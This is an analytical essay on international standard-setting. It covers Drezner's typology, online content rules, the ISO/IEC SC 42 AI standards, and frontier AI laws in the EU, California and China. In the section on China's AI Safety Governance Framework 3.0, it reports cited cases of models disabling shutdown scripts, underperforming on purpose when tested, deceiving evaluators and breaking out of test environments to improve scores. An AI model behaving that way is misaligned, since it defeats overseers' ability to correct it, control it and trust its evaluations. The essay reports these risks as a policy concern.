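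Disputes over money have continued under the common standard. In 2015 Chinese regulators fined Qualcomm $975 million over its licensing and made it lower its royalties on phones sold in China. In March 2026 the EU asked for a WTO panel on China's practice of setting worldwide licence terms for patents essential to a standard (*EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026*, 2026). Neither dispute has led anyone to build a separate network.

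Farmers replace seed far more often than operators replace radio masts, so a short equipment life can't be the whole explanation. The main obstacles to adjustment in the crop dispute are the shared silos and ships in America and public distrust in Europe, and neither has a set lifespan. American exporters could in principle cut prices to persuade European consumers to accept their maize, but lower prices don't address the concerns of people who think a food is unsafe or object to how it was made. Gene editing was the closest equivalent to a new generation of phone equipment. Gene-edited plants included few established products for the EU to protect, and inspectors could not reliably detect them anyway. The EU relaxed its rules only for those plants.

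Rival standards can therefore harmonise when switching costs fall, when the owners of the winning technology share enough of the gain, or when one side grows so large that joining it is worth the cost. The phone industry met all three conditions. A new penalty can also change a standard's category. When the Financial Action Task Force began to list countries in 2000, it turned rules that outsiders could ignore into a club standard.

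Leaving a common standard, like joining one, is cheaper when equipment has to be replaced anyway. China introduced TD-SCDMA at the start of the third generation, when its operators had to buy new equipment whichever system they chose. The industry expects the sixth generation around 2030, when operators will face the same choice again.

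## Rules for online content

Online content is Drezner's example of a sham standard, an empty text that leaves regulation to each state. Governments disagree more deeply about speech than about radio signals, and they gain much less from a common rule on what people may post online than from a common mobile standard. A phone that can't connect abroad is less useful, which helped to bring mobile operators back to one standard. A platform, by contrast, can hide a post from users in Germany and leave it visible in the United States, so each country can keep its own rule without breaking the service.

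### How to recognise a sham

A voluntary text is not necessarily a sham, and a treaty can be one. Raustiala (2017), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, points out that some agreements require deep changes of policy while others demand little or simply confirm what states already do. Some also set up institutions to monitor and punish violations, and others have no review at all. Four questions help to tell a working standard from a sham:

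- **Does the text name a measurable duty?** An outsider can measure whether a platform removes reported threats within 24 hours, but not whether it promotes a safer internet.
- **Does anyone check?** Someone other than the party itself needs access to the evidence.
- **Does a breach cost anything?** The cost may be a fine or a lost market. For a network standard such as TCP/IP, it is losing contact with other users.
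- **Did conduct change?** The comparison is with what the parties would have done without the text.

Compliance rates don't show whether a treaty changed how platforms behave. If a treaty requires platforms to act on 90 percent of reports within a day and they already act on 95 percent, every platform complies without changing anything. If they start at 40 percent and rise to 70, every platform is in breach, although the treaty may have done a lot of good. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* draws this distinction and notes that scholars have long suspected that much of international law has high compliance but little effect, because states write the rules they will have to follow.

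As soon as a text is published, anyone can check whether it imposes a duty, assigns someone to monitor compliance and sets a penalty, but a change in conduct may take years to show. Mock compliance, as seen with the money-laundering rules, can pass a quick inspection without changing conduct. The same questions apply to AI companies' safety pledges.

### Three positions that do not overlap

In the United States, the First Amendment prevents the government from punishing most speech, including much that is false or hateful. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 adds that a platform is not legally the publisher of what its users post. With some exceptions, people harmed by a post can therefore sue its author but not the platform. Drezner cites the legal scholar Eric Goldman, who calls this immunity "a globally unique policy".

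A platform in the EU is immune from liability for an illegal post only if it does not know the post is illegal, or acts quickly once it finds out. The Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps that rule and adds duties, with the heaviest on the largest platforms. These platforms must assess each year how their services might spread illegal content or harm children, pay for an outside audit, and give researchers access to public data. According to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*, the act took full effect in 2024 and allows fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

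China defines harmful content much more broadly. Drezner, drawing on work by Jufang Wang, gives the examples of "smearing national heroes and martyrs" and sabotaging state policies on national unity or religion.

These positions don't overlap. A post denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. A post mocking a dead Chinese revolutionary is a crime in China but not in Germany or the United States. A common rule that required platforms to delete either post would violate the First Amendment, and a treaty can't override the American Constitution. A common rule that protected both posts would override German and Chinese criminal law. In the worked example, a great power could always change its position if the benefit was large enough, but here the American government has no power to do so, whatever it might gain.

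Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, met this limit when they wrote the Convention on Cybercrime of 2001. The convention covers images of child sexual abuse, which the United States also bans. The drafters put the rules on racist and xenophobic material into a separate protocol because the Americans could not accept a ban on constitutional grounds. The United States ratified the convention in 2006 but has never joined the protocol. Great powers can therefore have a bargaining core for some kinds of online content but not others, so the category is too broad to treat as one subject.

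### Drezner's prediction and his reassessment

In 2007 Drezner wrote that countries had "wildly divergent preferences" about what to regulate online, and that even the United States and the EU had no bargaining core. He expected governments to block unwanted content with their own laws and create sham global standards. He counted Article 19, the UN's guarantee of free expression across borders, as a sham. Mueller disputed much of Drezner's account of the internet, but conceded in his Internet Governance Project essay that Drezner was right about how little effect Article 19 had.

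Drezner returned to the subject in *Why Global Platform Governance is a Sham*, which he drafted in 2022 and published as a book chapter in 2024. He found the prediction stronger than before. China had become a great power, and its rules on content were far stricter than those in Europe or the United States. Democracy had also declined in many countries, moving their governments' preferences closer to China's. His example is India, whose penal code punishes content meant to outrage religious feelings.

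The platforms had also changed, as network effects let a few giants displace smaller competitors and gain the money to fight regulation. These giants understand their own systems better than any regulator does, and skilled people tend to work for them because they pay much more than governments. Drezner admits that Chinese censors and the EU's competition authorities have both overruled platforms. The EU passed the DSA in 2022 despite the platforms' lobbying, so platform power explains American inaction better than it explains the lack of a global rule.

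Drezner rules out a club standard because the great powers would first have to agree with each other. He takes rival standards more seriously, since China and the rich democracies could each write rules and press other countries to follow them. But he doubts that either side could hold together. The United States and the EU already disagreed about content, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed American spying on allies' emails and calls. Even autocrats had become wary of giving China too much control over the internet because of its aggressive diplomacy. Having ruled out the other outcomes, Drezner expects no substantive global governance of content "for the next generation".

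Drezner's argument about trust is plausible, but it isn't part of his original theory. In the typology, great powers without a core produce rival standards if other states' positions are close to those of one great power, and Drezner says that a growing number are close to China's. He keeps his prediction of a sham standard by adding mistrust as a condition. If he can add conditions case by case, the theory becomes harder to prove wrong.

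### What has happened since

At the global level, events have mostly gone as Drezner expected. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which calls on social media companies to be more open about how they moderate content. The compact is not binding, sets no measurable duty for any platform and includes no penalties.

European regulation, by contrast, is enforced. By early December 2026 the European Commission had made 20 preliminary findings that a company had broken the DSA, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, and had fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and Elon Musk's X €120 million. Critics still call the Commission hesitant, and some of its cases have run for years.

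Outside auditors provide another check. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, because it refuses to verify ages across the whole site. A failed audit therefore does not guarantee a change in conduct. Other companies have made some changes. X now labels its paid blue checkmarks "premium" instead of "verified", and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to give researchers more data. Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content, and the Commission closed one of its cases in return.

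The American government has not only declined to copy these rules but actively opposed them. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, President Donald Trump called the fine "censorship". A few weeks later the State Department imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four others. In July 2026 members of Congress asked Trump to investigate the DSA under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Trump announced an investigation of the EU that same week, but according to *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine* (Ingham, 2026), the trigger was an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, not content.

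On 24 September the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal. It accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission's spokesman replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*. The court must first decide whether the United States has enough legal interest in the case to take part.

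The charge of censorship does not fit the fine very well, because the Commission penalised X for misleading checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and withholding data from researchers, not for anything its users had written. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, rejects the charge altogether, and says in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* (2026) that European law does not discriminate between viewpoints. The complaint that the EU singles out American companies is also weak for DSA fines, since the two Chinese retailers account for €750 million of the €870 million total. But a law that makes platforms reduce broad risks could lead them to remove lawful posts as a precaution, and these fines don't show how often that happens.

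This open conflict looks more like rival standards than Drezner expected. The Commission describes its digital rules as a benchmark for the rest of the world, Lee reports in *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU's fine*. Britain passed its own law on platform duties in 2023, and in 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for what users post. The United States has also exported its approach. Its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, in force since 2020, commits all three countries not to treat a platform as the author of its users' posts when deciding liability.

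Most countries are writing their own rules instead of adopting a great power's, and a platform can follow different rules in different countries. So the result is currently closer to Drezner's prediction of national regulation under empty global texts. Rival standards would emerge if governments began copying European or American law to keep access to those markets, as exporters of genetically modified crops partly did.

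Some scholars would not regard this as a failure. In *Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem*, Haggart (2019) argues that governments should aim for national systems that work together, each accountable to its own voters and none dominating the others.

### Why governments sign empty texts

Bach noted in his review of *All Politics Is Global* that an agreement that changes nothing can still satisfy political constituencies at home. Voters who want action see a signing ceremony and have little time to read the clauses, while the companies that real rules would affect can read them and see that they won't have to adjust.

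A government also gains goodwill by signing a harmless text, and it gives up almost nothing. Refusing would make it look obstructive to the other signatories, whose help it may need on a different subject.

Governments may also want to keep a forum going because leaving would be admitting that they had stopped trying. Negotiations on deforestation repeatedly failed to produce a policy agreement, but governments kept negotiating. According to *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005), they created the United Nations Forum on Forests and deliberately gave it no power to make decisions. Dimitrov sees this as evidence that environmental norms influence states even when they can't agree on what to do.

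### How a weak text can harden

Defenders of weak agreements reply that a forum with no power today may produce a real standard later. The best-known case is the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. By the early 1980s scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had capped its capacity to produce CFCs and proposed that all other countries cap theirs too.

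Governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained none. It committed them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. It would have failed most of the test for a sham. But they also agreed at Vienna to keep negotiating towards a protocol with actual controls.

Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits, and substitutes began to look feasible. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and halve it by 1999. Governments had to report their figures every year, and members had to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Poorer countries got ten more years. In 1990 the parties replaced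 the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out and created a fund to help developing countries pay for it. The world has since phased out roughly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals under the protocol.

This history only partly supports the defenders. The Vienna Convention gave diplomats a place to meet and a timetable, which probably saved years once the great powers were ready. They became ready because the evidence raised the gain from a common rule and the substitutes lowered the cost of adjusting. In Drezner's terms, a bargaining core appeared between 1985 and 1987, and the convention did little to create it. The forest forum has met since 2001 without producing a binding limit on deforestation.

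Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, warns against copying the usual sequence of environmental treaties, in which governments make commitments first and leave enforcement for later. He considers the evidence for this approach misleading and thinks it does not apply to global warming. More recent research, summarised on Oxford Law Blogs, examines when voluntary international standards make national rules stricter than local politics would predict. It starts from the puzzle that countries with very different politics have similar rules on corporate climate disclosure but very different rules on carbon credits.

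A general text on online content is unlikely to harden in this way, because no invention will make the First Amendment easier to change. Rules on narrower subjects have better prospects. Fraud, for example, is a crime in the United States, the EU and China, and the American Constitution does not protect it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little to stop scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that the measures the Commission wants include verifying advertisers' identities. An international rule requiring this might require Congress to amend Section 230, but would not require a change to the Constitution.

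## General AI standards at ISO and IEC

Experts from the United States, China and the EU have worked together on AI standards since 2018 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the AI subcommittee of ISO and the IEC. They have done so even though the three have no common rule on what people may post online. SC 42's standards are voluntary and cover all kinds of AI, from software that ranks job applicants to chatbots. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a small part of that range.

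### Who writes the standards

SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. Wael Diab, an American, has chaired it from the start, and ISO lists his term as ending at the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. In December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members, which are the national standards bodies with a vote, and 6 published standards. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members and 40 publications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

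Working groups do most of the drafting. In 2025 Irish experts led the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness, an American led the one on data, and a Japanese expert led the one on uses of AI. A Chinese expert led the group on computational approaches, which covers subjects such as training efficiency. SC 42 also runs six groups jointly with other committees, and Europeans led its side of five of them. A group's leader organises the discussion but can't dictate the text, so these posts are only a rough guide to influence. Each participating EU country votes through its own standards body, and the European Commission has no vote.

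Companies can also take advantage of the rule that each country has one vote. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts, including people who write AI standards, people in competing organisations, and users in government and business. Some said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. Such a company can then influence several votes. Poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain, although developing countries make up about a third of SC 42's members.

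### The main standards

SC 42 published its standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. It defines concepts such as bias and fairness, so that people writing other standards can use the same words for the same things. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives organisations guidance on managing the risks of AI.

ISO/IEC 42001 followed in December 2023. EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation follows to control its use of AI. It is a process standard, like ISO 9001 for quality, and outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. In 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against 42001.

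### What a certified firm has to do

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. A firm that sells a chatbot for chemistry questions, for example, would have to set out a procedure for these assessments and apply it to the chatbot, considering foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It would have to record the results and take them into account when deciding how to handle the risks. It would also have to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposed a significant change.

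Suppose the firm realises that someone might ask its chatbot for help making a poison. Its staff test the chatbot with 20 such questions, and it refuses 19 and answers one. The firm had decided to accept a failure rate of up to 10 percent, so a manager approves the release. An auditor can confirm that the firm has a procedure, followed it and kept records, so the firm could be certified.

But 20 questions are too few to measure the danger. A chatbot that answered one in five such questions would still answer no more than one of the 20 in about 7 percent of tests. The single answer in the actual test may also have been a usable recipe. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each firm set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a competitor that accepts no failures in 10,000 questions could hold the same certificate.

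Bureau Veritas, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, describes the certificate in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* as independent verification of a firm's processes for governing AI. A hospital could use it to check whether a supplier has anyone responsible for AI risks, but not to judge how dangerous the supplier's model is. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that a certificate for the model itself might lose its value soon after the audit, because large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, change so often.

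Roberts and Ziosi say that no public dataset shows who has adopted which standards. Their interviewees described low uptake of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 among the exceptions. The study mentions the AI developer Anthropic and the IT company Infosys in connection with 42001. One reason for the low uptake is that industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping guidance, which left some interviewees overwhelmed by the choice.

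### Why experts cooperate when governments do not

The cooperation in SC 42 is part of a wider pattern. Von Ingersleben-Seip, in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), observes that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standards bodies, but governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards in international organisations. She attributes the difference to the actors who belong to an organisation, the issues it deals with, and the strategic situations, or "games", those actors face.

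Engineers choosing a common format for describing training data are in a battle of the sexes game, because each would rather accept a rival's proposal than have no common format. A diplomat negotiating limits on facial recognition may prefer no agreement, because an agreement might mean giving up a policy that the diplomat's government values.

Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary, but SC 42's records support what she says about technical experts. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) covers 34 resolutions, which members passed unanimously unless the text notes otherwise. But many such resolutions start projects or set deadlines, so unanimity is better evidence that members are willing to keep working than that they agree on what a standard should say.

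Her three variables tend to change together, since engineers discuss technical issues in technical bodies and governments discuss ethics in diplomatic ones. This makes it harder to tell which variable matters most. A better test would give the same people a different kind of issue. SC 42 came close to this when its engineers took up bias, an ethical issue, and agreed on the part they could measure. Its 2021 report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness.

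Fairness itself is harder to standardise, because countries' laws differ. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a company's hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. If an employer interviews 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, which is below the threshold. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

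Governments might be reluctant to agree on ethics for either of two reasons. They might all want the same standard but hope to free-ride, letting other countries restrain their companies while their own carry on unrestrained. Or they might want different standards. Free-riders should find it fairly easy to agree on a text and then quarrel over monitoring, or cheat, whereas governments that want different standards should quarrel over the text itself.

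Either free-riding or different preferences could explain Von Ingersleben-Seip's pattern, but different preferences seem more likely. *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* finds key differences in how China, the United States and the EU view AI and approach its regulation. It also finds that all three want to compete for the lead on regulation, which gives them another reason to promote their own rules. In Drezner's terms, they probably lack a bargaining core on many ethical questions, and better monitoring would not create one. Free-riding could still be the main obstacle on a narrower subject where all three want the same result, such as keeping terrorists from using AI to make weapons.

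### Slow committees and fast models

SC 42 set up an advisory group on a management-system standard in October 2019 and approved the project plan a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 published the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years into the project, but the standard remained usable because a firm can apply the same management procedures to a new kind of model.

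AI terminology goes out of date quickly. ISO/IEC 22989 came out a few months before ChatGPT, and SC 42 later began an amendment to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months for the project and set a target publication date of October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The European version is planned for March 2027. The committee's backlog is also growing. In the year to September 2025, it published 8 documents and started 17 new projects. Its plans mention artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, only as a potential topic for five or more years ahead.

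Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. ISO and the IEC have faster procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. These are still slower than AI development, and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its preferred text through. Wider participation can cause further delay. Some interviewees said that new members reopened questions the group had almost reached consensus on.

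Roberts and Ziosi advise formal standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, meaning well-established ones, and to leave "leading-edge" problems to faster organisations. For example, SC 42 might write a general standard for how to evaluate a model, while another body supplied and updated the tests. They suggest that the tests could come from bodies such as MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces benchmarks, or government AI safety institutes. MLCommons already has a formal liaison with SC 42, but the institutes' links with standards bodies appeared weak.

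They do not want the faster organisations to replace ISO the way the Internet Engineering Task Force largely did for internet protocols. TCP/IP was a network standard, but an AI safety standard needs outside pressure, which ISO's established certification system can help provide.

Cihon put more emphasis on joining the formal bodies, and in 2019 he urged leading AI companies to learn how standards committees work and take part in them. He expected standards to become more contentious, as they had in telecommunications, so he wanted legitimate ground rules in place early. He also thought a credible commitment to a standard could help competing companies trust each other, because each would learn something about the others' practices without anyone publishing a dangerous model.

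The leading AI developers were "conspicuously absent" from the committees when Cihon wrote. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees later said much the same about OpenAI and several other companies, which had no tradition of standards work and little incentive to start. Their absence is a serious problem for Cihon's strategy, but it doesn't show that the strategy would have failed if the companies had followed it.

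The two proposals overlap, because Cihon also suggested that researchers could develop some standards independently and transfer them to an international body later. Roberts and Ziosi make the stronger argument about tests for frontier models, because a committee that needs three years to define generative AI can't keep such tests up to date. But their interviews concerned fairness in LLMs, and they caution that this case is not representative of all AI standards. People would probably disagree less about whether a model should help someone build a weapon than about what counts as fair, so disagreement over values may be a smaller problem for safety tests, though committees would still be too slow.

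Faster organisations have their own weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, which Roberts and Ziosi also mention, is a group of AI companies, so relying on it would let developers help write the tests they must pass. If several bodies publish competing guidance, a company can choose whichever is easiest. Cihon's advice to take part still makes sense for the standards that SC 42 will write anyway. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five.

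### Whether the agreement is deep

SC 42's standards mostly fit Drezner's category of harmonised standards. A shared vocabulary and a certificate that customers in many countries recognise bring modest gains, but governments have to adjust very little to get them. The great powers and most other participating countries can therefore accept the same text. Any enforcement comes from auditors and customers.

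A process standard like ISO/IEC 42001 is also easier to agree on because it can leave disputed limits to each firm. In the worked example, great powers at 0 and 10 have no core when a common standard is worth 4 to each. If they instead agree that every firm must write down and follow its own limit, neither power has to move. If the common procedure is worth 2 to each power and the paperwork reduces that gain by 1, both still gain 1. The procedure is worth less than 4 because customers learn that a firm has a limit, but not whether the limit is safe.

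ISO and IEC standards cover only part of what European regulators need. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, notes that many of the European standards that can support the EU's AI Act are adopted ISO and IEC texts. But Roberts and Ziosi report that in other areas international standards were inadequate for spelling out what the law requires. The international texts can suit 49 countries partly because they leave open questions that a law has to settle.

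ISO/IEC 42001 is not a sham by the test used for online content, because an auditor can check the duties it imposes and a firm that neglects them can lose its certificate. But the lack of adoption data makes it hard to know how much the standard has changed what firms do. An agreement that requires little of its parties can also be valuable, as a common vocabulary is, but a limit on dangerous models protects the public only if it sometimes stops a release that a company wants.

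Some of SC 42's newer work comes closer to such costly questions. The *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists a possible standard on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. By 2025 the committee had also started work on the reporting of AI incidents. Its members may well agree on a form for such reports, but agreeing on which incidents a company must disclose will be harder, because that could force companies to reveal failures they would rather keep private.

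## Frontier AI rules in Europe, the United States and China

Lawmakers have moved faster than SC 42 on which AI failures a company must disclose. The EU and California already require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. China is drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These rules differ, but they are not yet rival standards like those for British and Italian sockets, because one safety plan might satisfy both the EU and California.

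### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, these makers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

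A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the number of text fragments it learns from, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion fragments would need 2.4 × 10^25 calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's threshold of 10^26.

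The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance. Its chapter on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

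For each danger, the developer defines capability tiers in advance and writes down which safeguards each tier calls for. It then tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) follows this sequence and adds an estimate of when a model may reach the next tier. As with ISO/IEC 42001, companies mostly choose their own limits, but here the developer sends its report to the Commission's AI Office, which reads the reasoning and can object to it. The code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

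Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

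It is less certain that the Commission can check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The latest enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) is that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, which warns that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls for the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

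### The standards that came late

The AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The law states these duties in general terms and relies on EU harmonised standards for the details. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Legal 500, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons given in the law's recitals include the late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

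The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Code of Practice covers these duties until a harmonised standard exists. The experts wrote it in about nine months, but it offers less legal protection because only a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a model complies. Roberts and Ziosi described this trade-off between slow formal committees and faster bodies with less authority. The delay also makes the high-risk rules harder to copy, since a foreign government or company has no finished specification to adopt.

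### American state laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a technical centre within the Commerce Department's standards institute, writes guidance and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, but Congress has given it no power to stop a release.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on how they applied it.

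SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. The law does not cover manipulation. It requires large developers to report to the state on risks from models they use only internally. The EU's AI Act largely leaves out such models because it mainly applies to those a company places on the European market.

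New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. It allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Neither state requires a licence or a government test before release. A developer that publishes a weak safety framework and follows it has probably complied. These laws work mainly by making a company's promises public and making it an offence to break them or lie about them.

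### China's framework and its binding rules

China's cyberspace regulator, the CAC, works closely with TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. On 14 September 2026, TC260 issued the third edition of its AI safety framework under the regulator's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The industry ministry announced its own AI standards committee in late 2024. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) describes a state-led project to test large models for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

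TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes several of the dangers that worry Western researchers. It warns that a model may acquire access and resources without permission, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, of models that did worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested, and of models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control.

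The framework is guidance and sets no penalties, though Mills calls it a mandate. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said of the framework's previous edition that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue binding rules after those on generative AI, and had instead kept its influence through TC260's annual updates.

China's main binding rules for chatbots date from August 2023. They require generated content to follow the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues, and to avoid disrupting the economic or social order (Al-Maamari, 2025, *Between Innovation and Oversight*). A company that offers a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot. Under the test TC260 set out in 2024, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more,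 and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion of state power to discrimination and invasion of privacy.

This standard is more exact than anything in the EU's code or California's law, but unlike them it measures how often a chatbot gives bad answers. A chatbot could pass after giving 100 bad answers in 1,000. That rate may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but not for instructions on making a nerve agent.

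Binding rules on loss of control are beginning to appear in China. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China is also preparing a mandatory standard for agents, which would be the first of its kind in the world, says Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. It has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has promoted.

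| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models above 10^25 calculations | Models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million | Generative AI services open to the public, whatever their size |
| Risks | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by a model, loss of control | Binding: political and other illegal content, bias, privacy. Guidance: cyberattacks, loss of control and many others |
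| Who tests | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the Commission may test too | The developer, which must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The developer or an outside institution, with official review |
| What is public | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where necessary | The safety framework and a report on each new model | A list of registered services, but few test results |
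| Cost of a breach | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, or removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Warnings, suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### Differences of procedure and of purpose

Governments can make their rules compatible without making them identical. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for this deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, which is partly meant to help companies trade across borders.

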